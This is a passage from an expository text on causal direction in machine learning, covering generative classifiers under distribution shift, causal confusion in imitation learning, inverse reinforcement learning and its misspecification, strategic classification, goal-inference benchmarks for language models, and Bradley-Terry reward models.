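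For text, Li and colleagues used an *autoregressive* language model, which predicts each word from the words before it. They put a symbol for the label at the start of each training text. To classify a new text, they run the model once for each label and multiply the probabilities of the words:

P(x | y) = P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | x₁, y) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, y) × …

For example, a model might give these probabilities for the comment "just go away":

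| Label | "just" | "go" | "away" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00020 |
| Not toxic | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |

The comment is four times as probable under the toxic label as under the other. It therefore has an 80% chance of being toxic if half of all comments are toxic, but a 31% chance if only 10% are. Li and colleagues describe their text classifier as picking the label with the larger product, which amounts to treating the labels as equally common.

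### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested these classifiers on five standard benchmarks. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but the background usually indicates the answer. In CelebA, it has to decide whether a person is blond, and very few of the blond people are men. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue, some with tumours, and the test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. In FMoW, the task is to identify what the buildings or land in a satellite image are used for, and the test images come from a different period than the training images. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of particular social groups can mislead the model.

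Li and colleagues compared the generative classifiers with ordinary discriminative training and three discriminative methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Two give more weight to examples that an earlier or deliberately biased network gets wrong, and the third balances the labels. They chose every method's settings by its accuracy on data like the training data, so none benefited from access to the test environment, unlike invariant risk minimization on Coloured MNIST.

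| Benchmark | Before the shift: ordinary training | Before the shift: generative | After the shift: ordinary training | After the shift: best discriminative | After the shift: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
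| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The figures after the shift are worst-group accuracies, except for Camelyon, where they are average accuracy at the new hospital.

The generative classifier was the most accurate after the shift on all five benchmarks, but its lead ranged from 0.5 to 46.5 points. On CelebA, balancing the labels worked almost as well and gave higher accuracy before the shift (94.1%). On CivilComments, the generative classifier was about 11 points less accurate than ordinary training before the shift, a large loss compared with its 3.3-point lead over the best alternative after it. On FMoW, it was more accurate than ordinary training both before and after the shift, but its accuracy fell more, by 27.0 points against 23.6.

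Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy before the shift against accuracy after it, for many versions of each model. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative and discriminative classifiers fall on the same line. The generative classifier's large lead on Waterbirds after the shift is therefore about what its much higher accuracy on ordinary test images would predict. On CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon, the generative classifiers lie above the discriminative classifiers' line, so they do better after the shift than discriminative classifiers with the same accuracy before it. This is stronger evidence that the two kinds of model generalize differently. The generative classifiers showed the same advantage on two more image datasets, whose test sets contain different varieties of the same classes, though the advantage was much larger on one than on the other.

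All the classifiers started without pre-training, but the diffusion models received images that a pre-trained network had compressed. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple method fitted to each dataset, accuracy after the shift fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds and rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon. Both new accuracies are still well above the discriminative results. They also pre-trained a discriminative network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which improved its results on CelebA, but it remained far behind the diffusion models.

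### Why the generative classifiers did better

Li and colleagues think the difference comes from what each kind of model needs to learn. A discriminative classifier can fit most of the training data by using a spurious feature, after which those examples contribute little to further training. It may then memorize the exceptions. A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so it still needs to learn the bird even after it has learned the background.

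To test this, they measured gradients, which show how strongly each example is still changing the model. On CivilComments, the discriminative model's gradients soon vanished for comments where the spurious feature predicted the correct label. For the other comments, they started high and shrank later. The generative model's gradients were similar for both groups and grew slightly during training. These results fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because a generative model can always make a training example a little more probable, so its gradients would persist even if it were learning useless details.

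Another possibility was that learning to predict text gives a model better features in general. Li and colleagues tested this by moving the label from the start of each comment to the end. The model then learns P(X) from the words and P(Y | X) from the final label, with the same architecture and the same number of parameters:

| What the model learns | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
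| P(Y ∣ X) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| P(X) and P(Y ∣ X) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| P(X ∣ Y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning P(X) as well barely changed the results, so Li and colleagues rejected this explanation. A perfect model would classify comments identically with the label in either position, so the difference between the two positions must come from imperfect fitting or from how the models choose a label.

However, the 26-point gap overstates the generative classifier's advantage over discriminative classifiers in general. The discriminative model in the main comparison had a different architecture and reached 53.3% with ordinary training.

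Part of the remaining lead could also come from the decision rule. If toxic comments are rare, a classifier that treats the labels as equally common will flag more comments as toxic, as with "just go away". That improves accuracy on toxic comments and reduces it on the much larger number of harmless ones, as happened with the generative classifier. Lowering a discriminative classifier's threshold for calling a comment toxic might have a similar effect. Balancing the labels, a related adjustment, raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 58.1% and lowered average accuracy by only half a point.

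Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative image network had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks gave little or no improvement. On CivilComments, the generative classifier was smaller than the discriminative one. Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments but worse at Camelyon's new hospital, perhaps because they overfitted the limited training data.

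### A Gaussian example

Li and colleagues used a simple artificial dataset to work out when each kind of classifier wins. The label y is +1 or −1, and it produces three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a bell curve centred on y, with standard deviation σ.
- The spurious feature equals yB 90% of the time and −yB otherwise, where B is its size.
- The 1,024 noise features have nothing to do with the label.

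LDA was first compared with logistic regression at σ = 0.15, where the core feature alone gives the right label essentially every time. The two were about equally accurate on average, but LDA did almost as well on the minority, the 10% of cases where the spurious feature indicates the wrong label, as on the majority. LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on that feature until it had thousands of examples.

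Logistic regression behaves this way because, when more than one rule fits every training example, it moves towards the one with the smallest weights. Suppose B = 1. Using the core feature alone, the model needs a weight of about 1 to reach a score of 1. Where the core and spurious features agree, a weight of ½ on each is enough, and the squared weights add up to ½ instead of 1. Examples where the two features disagree then score near zero, but the model can memorize them with small weights on the noise features.

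LDA chooses its weights differently. Ignoring estimation error, it gives each feature here a weight equal to the difference between its averages for the two labels, divided by its variance within a label. With B = 1, the spurious feature averages +0.8 for one label and −0.8 for the other, with a variance of 0.36:

| Feature | LDA weight at σ = 0.15 | LDA weight at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Core: 2/σ² | 88.9 | 5.6 |
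| Spurious: 1.6/0.36 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

LDA ignores the spurious feature at σ = 0.15 only because the core feature is so consistent. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the minority. The equations give these accuracies at σ = 0.6 with unlimited training data:

| Rule | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
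| Logistic regression | 99.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% |
| LDA | 99.9% | 63.1% | 96.2% |

The spurious feature changes the odds by a factor of nine, so its weight should be about 2.2. LDA gives it twice that, because it assumes the feature follows a bell curve when it takes only two values. Ng and Jordan identified this disadvantage: a generative model with a wrong assumption ends up with a higher error than its discriminative counterpart. At σ = 0.15, both methods would be almost perfect with unlimited data, so LDA leads there because it needs fewer examples.

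Li and colleagues then varied the size of the spurious feature and the strength of the noise, with 32 training examples. When the noise was strong, LDA did better both on average and on the minority, because logistic regression overfitted. When it was weak, logistic regression did better on both. Between these extremes, logistic regression often did better on average and LDA on the minority, as they found on CelebA and CivilComments.

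### Does causal direction explain the result?

The Gaussian example is evidence that causal direction doesn't predict robustness to distribution shift. The label causes every feature that carries information about it both when σ is 0.15 and when it is 0.6, but a different classifier is better in each case. The two cases differ in how consistently the core feature indicates the label.

Li and colleagues don't sort their benchmarks by causal direction. The sorting below is an interpretation, based on how each label plausibly arose, and some of the entries are debatable:

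| Benchmark | Where the label came from | Direction of the task | Generative lead after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | The species shapes the bird's appearance, and the benchmark's creators matched backgrounds to labels | Effect to cause | 46.5 points |
| Camelyon | A tumour changes the tissue, and experts mark it on the image | Effect to cause if the target is the tumour | 12.5 points |
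| FMoW | The use of a site shapes its appearance, and people label the image | Effect to cause if the target is the real use | 4.0 points |
| CelebA | People judge hair colour from a photograph | Cause to effect if the target is their judgement | 0.5 points |
| CivilComments | Raters read a comment and judge whether it is toxic | Cause to effect | 3.3 points |

CivilComments is the clearest cause-to-effect task, because the classifier uses a comment's text to predict how raters reacted to it. The generative classifier still had the best worst-group accuracy on this task, so its advantage isn't limited to effect-to-cause tasks.

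The largest leads do occur in effect-to-cause tasks, so direction might affect the size of the advantage. But five benchmarks are too few to tell, especially since CivilComments is also the only text benchmark and the Waterbirds result largely reflects higher accuracy before the shift. A better test would use the same architecture on many datasets of each kind, or on the same texts labelled once by their writers and once by readers.

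A more basic problem is that these benchmarks don't test label shift, for which Schölkopf and colleagues made their recommendation. In Camelyon, a new hospital may stain its slides differently, which changes how both tumours and healthy tissue look. In CelebA, nearly all the blond people in the training data are women, but a model may be tested on blond men. P(X | Y) changes in both cases, so independence of mechanisms gives no reason to expect a generative classifier to do better. Li and colleagues also skipped the step that Schölkopf and colleagues recommended, which is to update P(Y) for the new environment.

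*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which examines ways to judge how reliable a generative classifier's individual predictions are, distinguishes two kinds of difference between distributions. The distribution a classifier has learned may differ from the training distribution, because of wrong assumptions or too little data, and the training distribution may differ from that of the data the classifier is used on. The advantage that Li and colleagues describe comes from the first kind of difference, while the 2012 argument is about the second.

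### Noisy text and computing cost

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on nine text datasets, including film reviews, news articles and tweets. They trained five kinds of model in three sizes, with up to seven amounts of training data. Among the smallest models, only the discriminative one kept improving as the data increased. Among the largest, the autoregressive and diffusion classifiers did better with little data, but their lead shrank as the data increased. With all the data, the best large model was one trained to fill in missing words, which predicts the label as if it were a missing word.

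Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts to see how much each large model could tolerate before its score fell by 10%:

| Model | Share of words deleted | Share of words replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 51% | 32% |
| Autoregressive | 38% | 29% |
| Diffusion | 54% | 36% |

When inputs were randomly damaged, the autoregressive classifier, the kind that Li and colleagues used on CivilComments, was less robust than the discriminative one, while the diffusion classifier was slightly more robust. Being generative therefore doesn't make a classifier robust to every change in its inputs. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because random damage is very different from a spurious feature that no longer predicts the label. Kasa and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to distribution shift.

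Their diffusion classifier also outputs only a label, without probabilities. An engineer who learned that some labels had become rarer would therefore have no probabilities to adjust, and would lose the main benefit that Schölkopf and colleagues expected from a generative classifier. On the dataset that Kasa and colleagues examined most closely, the discriminative model's probabilities were well calibrated with any amount of data, so an engineer could have adjusted those instead.

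Generative classifiers also need more computation to classify an input. A discriminative classifier processes each input once, while an autoregressive classifier processes it once per label, although these passes can run in parallel. The diffusion classifier of Li and colleagues tests 100 noise samples for each label, so choosing between two labels takes 200 passes through a network with 15 times as many parameters as the smallest discriminative one. On FMoW, which has many more labels, it runs extra tests on the five most likely labels. Training took a manageable two or three days on a single graphics processor, but Li and colleagues say that classifying new inputs takes an impractical amount of computation.

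## Human behaviour: copying actions and inferring goals

A program can learn two tasks with opposite causal directions from recordings of people's behaviour. In *imitation learning*, it learns to predict what a person does in each situation. The situation helps cause the action, so the prediction goes from cause to effect. In goal inference, the program infers what the person was trying to achieve from their actions, which goes from effect to cause. Researchers often call this *inverse reinforcement learning* when the program describes the goal with a *reward function*, which scores each outcome or action.

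According to the task claim, imitation should cope better when the inputs change. One of the best-known failures of imitation learning suggests otherwise.

### A car that brakes when its brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

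Suppose a recording lasts 100 moments, and the driver brakes for a pedestrian from moment 41 to moment 50. The light lags the braking by one moment, so it is on from 42 to 51. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at moments 41 and 51, which makes it 98% accurate on the recording. On the road, the light can't come on until the car brakes, so a car that follows this rule never brakes.

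The task runs from cause to effect, but one of its inputs, the light, isn't a cause of the braking. The light at moment 45 is an effect of the braking at moment 44, and it predicts the braking at moment 45 only because the pedestrian is still there. The example is therefore better evidence for the advice to rely on causal features than for any claim about whole tasks.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in simulations instead of building this car. They added the previous action to the networks' inputs, since people and programs often repeat what they have just done. The tasks were MountainCar (driving up a steep hill), Hopper (controlling a one-legged robot) and three Atari games, in which a number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. Networks without this extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks with it needed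 many more demonstrations to do so or never did. Yet all the networks had almost no error on held-out recordings of the expert. In Pong, the networks with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

Another research group had found the same pattern when training networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions. De Haan and colleagues reproduce these figures:

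| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures vary a lot (their standard deviations are 5.72 and 2.55), but the network with less information did better on every driving measure. An engineer who chose between the two networks by their accuracy on recordings would have picked the one that drove worse.

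### Finding out what the expert responds to

The proposed fix is to work out which inputs cause the expert's actions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, too many to train a network for each. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a single network, hiding a random set of inputs at each step and giving the network a list of which ones were hidden. The trained network can then act on any set of inputs. They ran it with different sets, recorded the total reward for each, and estimated how much each input raises or lowers the reward.

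In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong and UpNDown, it did as well as a similar network that was not given the previous action. The program can also query the expert in situations where the different sets of inputs lead to different actions. This took far fewer queries in MountainCar and Hopper than DAgger, a standard method that queries the expert about situations the learner's own actions lead to, but it didn't work in the Atari games.

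Both versions depend on inputs that each describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 for learning by trying and from −140 to −165 for learning by asking. They tested the fix only in these simple settings and left realistic driving to future work.

### Confusion about causes or a shift in the inputs?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. In these experiments the learner can see everything that matters, so there is no hidden common cause. With a flexible enough model and unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, ordinary imitation would find the right rule. In the braking example, the driver brakes at moment 41, when there is a pedestrian and no light, but not at moment 51, when there is a light and no pedestrian. A model that fits both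 moments has to rely on the pedestrian, but these two moments make up only 2% of the recording.

On this account, the learner makes small mistakes because its data or model is limited, and each mistake changes what it sees next. Spencer and colleagues cite a bound showing that a learner with error rate ε on the expert's recordings may make up to T²ε extra mistakes over T steps, compared with about Tε if it can keep asking the expert for advice. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is up to 100 extra mistakes, or one at every step, instead of about one.

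They distinguish three situations:

- **The model can match the expert.** Collecting more data is enough.
- **The model can't match the expert, but the expert occasionally visited every state the learner will reach.** A simulator can show which states the learner reaches, and an engineer can adjust the training for the difference without asking the expert anything more.
- **The model can't match the expert, and the learner reaches states the expert never visited.** Someone has to ask the expert.

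Spencer and colleagues found that ordinary imitation did very well on the benchmarks they examined, and they take this as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy. They accept that a hidden common cause would make imitation fail even with unlimited data.

If they are right, the brake light is a case of covariate shift. The human driver's P(action | situation) never changed, so the old conditional still applies, as the theory implies. The car fails because it never learned that conditional properly. Schölkopf and colleagues' warning about new inputs matters especially for imitation, because a learner's own actions produce those inputs.

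Later researchers have looked for less demanding fixes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action, which lets the program learn from recordings alone. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) only requires control over the state in which each attempt begins. Under the paper's assumptions, it never hides an input that influences the expert.

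The problem persists in larger models. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes robots that are meant to follow spoken or written instructions but respond mainly to what they see, because in training the scene already determined what to do. More data helps only if the relevant factors vary, for instance if the same scene appears with different instructions. Permanently removing a misleading camera view can help with one task but remove information needed for another.

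### Inferring a goal from an action

Goal inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) P(goal)

The usual model of P(action | goal) assumes that people are more likely to choose actions that serve their goals better:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility of the action for that goal)

The number β measures how consistent people are. They choose at random if β = 0 and almost always choose the best action if β is large. Reward models trained on people's comparisons of answers typically use a version of the same formula.

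Suppose every visitor to a café wants either coffee or tea, and each drink has its own counter. Going to the counter for the drink they want has a utility of 1, and going to the other has a utility of 0. With β = 2, a visitor goes to the right counter with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. A program fitted to these visitors then faces one of three changes:

| | At first | Fewer want coffee | Less consistent visitors | Both changes |
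|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors who want coffee | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| β | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing the right counter | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Visitors at the coffee counter | 50% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance that a visitor there wants coffee | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The original program gives 0.88 in every column. The label-shift correction that worked for the medical test will work here if only tastes have changed. But if visitors have become less consistent, the mechanism has changed, and we can't tell that from the share at each counter.

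Repeat visits would reveal the change. If each visitor always wants the same drink and chooses independently each time, two visits by the same person end at the same counter 79% of the time when β = 2, but only 53% of the time when β = 0.5. Without such data, the error in the inferred odds grows with each observation. After three visits to the coffee counter, starting from even odds, the original program calculates a 99.8% chance that someone wants coffee, when the correct figure is 82%.

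An imitator predicts which counter a visitor will go to. If its inputs include the drink each visitor wants, its predictions stay correct when tastes change, as the task claim implies, but go wrong when visitors become less consistent. Recordings of behaviour usually show the situation but not the goal. An imitator trained without the goals would have learned that half of visitors go to the coffee counter, and its predictions would be wrong once only 20% do. Imitation is robust to a change in how common the causes are only if its inputs include the important causes.

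Goal inference has an advantage when the environment changes. If the café swaps its two counters, an imitator that learned where people walk will send coffee drinkers to the tea counter, while a program that has inferred who wants coffee can work out the new route. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give this as the reason for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour. Inferring goals from actions, which runs from effect to cause, is harder than copying the actions, but what is learned may carry over better to a new environment.

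Inferring goals also requires more knowledge of the situation than copying actions. If the tea counter is closed, a visitor at the coffee counter gives no evidence about what visitors want. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) makes this point about two people sharing a burrito, an act whose meaning depends on what else they could have done, and uses language models to suggest the alternatives. People may also be mistaken about their options. The model in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore infers beliefs and goals together, so it can still infer that someone who walks up to a closed counter wants what the counter used to sell.

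### What behaviour alone can't reveal

No test can confirm a person's goals the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing more behaviour doesn't solve this problem. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

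Take someone who usually goes to the coffee counter:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Usually picks what they want |
| To avoid coffee | Usually picks what they don't want |
| Nothing in particular | Goes to the coffee counter out of habit |

Making β negative and reversing the sign of every utility leaves the probabilities in the choice formula unchanged. Moving the coffee counter might expose a simple habit, but some other combination of goals and biases would fit the new behaviour just as well. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, more than one combination still fits.

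Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help with this kind of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The habit explanation contains little else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases contains more, so it is probably longer. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the realistic one, so the two are about equally simple. These lengths depend on the programming language, but an ordinary language is unlikely to change the conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann present parts of the argument as semi-formal.

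They conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's goals or rationality that it can't infer from behaviour. Hardly anyone would object to some of these, such as the assumption that β is positive, which rules out a person who always picks what they don't want. Others are controversial. For example, a man who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop but be unable to. A program that assumes he is roughly rational will help him buy cigarettes. People disagree less about such cases than one might expect from the theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share many of the assumptions a program would need.

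### When a slightly wrong model of choice is good enough

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes are harmless if a program has unlimited data on one person's behaviour and infers a reward function using the exponential formula:

- **Only β is wrong.** The inferred reward function still ranks all possible ways of behaving correctly.
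- **The person makes other kinds of mistakes, but the best action is always the most likely one.** The program still identifies the best behaviour, but may rank the alternatives wrongly.
- **The program is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what actions lead to.** It may get even the best behaviour wrong.

A wrong β turned the right answer of 0.62 into 0.88 in the café example, but it is harmless when the program only has to learn which option a person prefers from her repeated choices. In the café, the program already had fixed utilities and had to judge a stranger from one action, so an error in β directly changed the probability. Suppose instead that it watches one visitor many times and sees her at the coffee counter on 62% of visits. If it assumes β = 2 when the true value is 0.5, it will conclude that coffee is worth 0.25 more to her than tea, when the real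 difference is 1, but it will still rank coffee first.

These results concern exact agreement and leave open how large the errors are when a model is nearly right. Hong and colleagues give two answers. In the pessimistic one, they prove that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still lead it to infer a very wrong reward function. Their proof constructs a person whose choices depart from the model at precisely the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

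Their optimistic theorem says that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of choice

The reward here is a set of numbers to estimate. The model's error is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the reward's error. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition requires that if an action becomes less attractive as one of the reward's numbers rises, it doesn't become more attractive again as that number keeps rising. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

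Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In the grid worlds, simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated the 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. For Lunar Lander, they also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained an imitator on these recordings and treated it as the true model of human choice. The error in the inferred landing site fell without sudden jumps as the assumed model moved from a near-perfect player towards the imitator.

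This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways to be badly wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still favour opposite behaviour. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They use a measure that depends on how reward functions rank behaviour. With it, they prove that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the exponential one, arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

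This can happen when someone barely prefers coffee to tea. If β = 2, she chooses coffee 50.5% of the time when it is worth 0.01 more to her than tea, and 49.5% of the time when it is worth 0.01 less. An error of one percentage point is therefore enough to reverse her inferred preference. Such a mistake would do her very little harm, but the measure ignores the overall size of the rewards and counts it as a complete reversal.

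Errors about discounting are more worrying. A reward function might give a bonus of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, who values each step at 0.9 times the one before, the two cancel out. They then have no effect on behaviour, so a program inferring the reward function from behaviour can't rule them out. If the discount factor is really 0.91, the penalty outweighs the bonus by 10, and multiplying both by a thousand would make the difference 10,000. Skalse and Abate show that any error in the discount factor, however small, can therefore lead to a badly wrong reward function.

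They acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of these results, which largely reconciles the two papers. Small errors in the model of choice are likely to cause only small errors in the inferred goal when a few numbers describe that goal, one answer fits the data best, and behaviour changes steadily with those numbers. These conditions hold when the goal is a landing site, but probably not when it is a person's values as a whole.

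Larger errors do the most damage when they are systematic. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that short-sighted people were merely inconsistent made inference much worse. Assuming the right kind of bias often recovered much of the loss, even when the assumed strength was wrong. An engineer who can't measure a bias exactly may still benefit from knowing what kind it is.

### People who respond to being judged

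People may change their behaviour when they know someone is judging them. Loan applicants, for example, might move to a richer neighbourhood. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, discuss a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who realize this may contribute more. Whether that makes them better engineers depends on the causal direction, that is, whether contributing builds skill or skilled people are more likely to contribute.

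Say that 500 of 1,000 applicants are skilled, and that 80% of contributors and 20% of the others are skilled. Half of all applicants contribute. Once the company starts screening, 200 more do:

| | Before screening | After, if skill causes contributions | After, if contributions cause skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who contribute | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| Contributors who are skilled | 80% | 57% | 80% |
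| All applicants who are skilled | 50% | 50% | 62% |

The middle column assumes that all 200 newcomers remain unskilled. Miller and colleagues call this *gaming*, because it changes the prediction without changing the quality being predicted. They call the outcome in the last column *improvement*. In this example, the causal direction of the feature predicts robustness. If contributions are an effect of skill, the screening makes them weaker evidence of skill, but if they cause skill, P(skill | contributions) stays the same.

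The rule has exceptions. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a cause affects a person's quality, quality affects a feature, and the classifier uses only that feature. People still improve if changing the cause and the feature together takes less effort than changing the feature alone. For instance, if practising makes it much easier to contribute code, applicants may respond to the screening by practising. The company therefore needs to know how much effort each response takes as well as what causes what. It can't avoid the causal question, because Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure that could reliably design classifiers to encourage improvement could also be used to discover the causal relationships between the variables.

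*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) also studies cases where changing the inputs changes the outcome, and describes research on strategic responses as still far from usable in real social settings.

Goal inference can have the same problem. If the café gave discounts to anyone it thought preferred tea, some coffee drinkers would start visiting the tea counter. P(action | goal) would then change because the café was using it to infer who preferred tea.

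### How well language models infer goals

Recent tests show that language models can infer goals, with large differences between models. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models part of a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks or delivering packages, along with an average of about 14 possible goals. They compared the models with a conventional program that lists the steps each goal requires and checks how many have already happened. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model ranked joint first:

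| Share of actions shown | Conventional program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B's early lead is smaller than it looks. With 10% of the actions, its answers had an average of 4.9 goals tied as most likely, compared with 1.3 for the conventional program. The dip in GPT-5.4's accuracy may have a similar explanation, since the number of tied goals in its answers fell from 4.6 to 2.0.

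GPT-4o was no more accurate with the full sequence than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior expectations about which goals are likely. In terms of Bayes' rule, it used P(goal) and made little use of P(action | goal). Such a model should do especially badly where people's goals differ from those expectations, although the test didn't vary how well the two matched.

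In other tests, models infer goals that people don't have. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) asks models to work out from a record of someone's screen what help the person might want. GPT-5.2 found 84.5% of the real intentions, close to the 89.7% that people found. But the best model scored only 28 overall, against 90 for people, mainly because the models reported intentions when there were none. A program that overestimates how often people want something would make this error. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) asks models to identify all of a person's goals from their plan when a robot knows only some of them, and it also counts the goals that models wrongly add.

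Adding explicit structure seems to help models infer goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combined a language model with the kind of Bayesian calculation used in the café example. On benchmark questions about what a person searching an apartment is looking for, this combination was more accurate overall than other text-based methods. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) got close to human accuracy on the same benchmark by keeping a verified record of where everything was. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from losing track of the situation rather than from difficulty reasoning from effects to causes.

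The correct description of a person's goal can also be uncertain. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) cites a study in which people described the intention behind recorded sessions of web and phone use. Their descriptions matched each other in only 80% of the web sessions and 76% of the phone sessions. A model trained on such descriptions would learn what observers think people want, just as a digit reader trained on annotations learns what annotators see.

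## Human preferences: reward models for language models

Developers of language models also need to know what people want, and they often find out by asking people to compare answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developers train a reward model on many of these choices to score each answer, then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

### From pairs of answers to a score

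Reward models typically use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is the choice formula from the café example, with β = 1 and scores in place of utilities. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The predicted chance that the rater prefers A is e²/(e² + e), or 73%.

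Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gave A a probability of about 73%, this loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B, so surprising choices change the model more. If raters pick A 90% of the time, the average loss is lowest when A's score is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than B's.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

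### Verdicts and wants

The causal direction of the task depends on what the reward model is for. The answers help cause the rater's verdict, so predicting the verdict from the answers goes from cause to effect. What the rater wants also helps cause the verdict, so inferring what the rater wants from the verdict goes from effect to cause. If the rater also wrote the prompt, what they wanted helped cause both the prompt and the verdict, just as a bank customer's intent causes their message.

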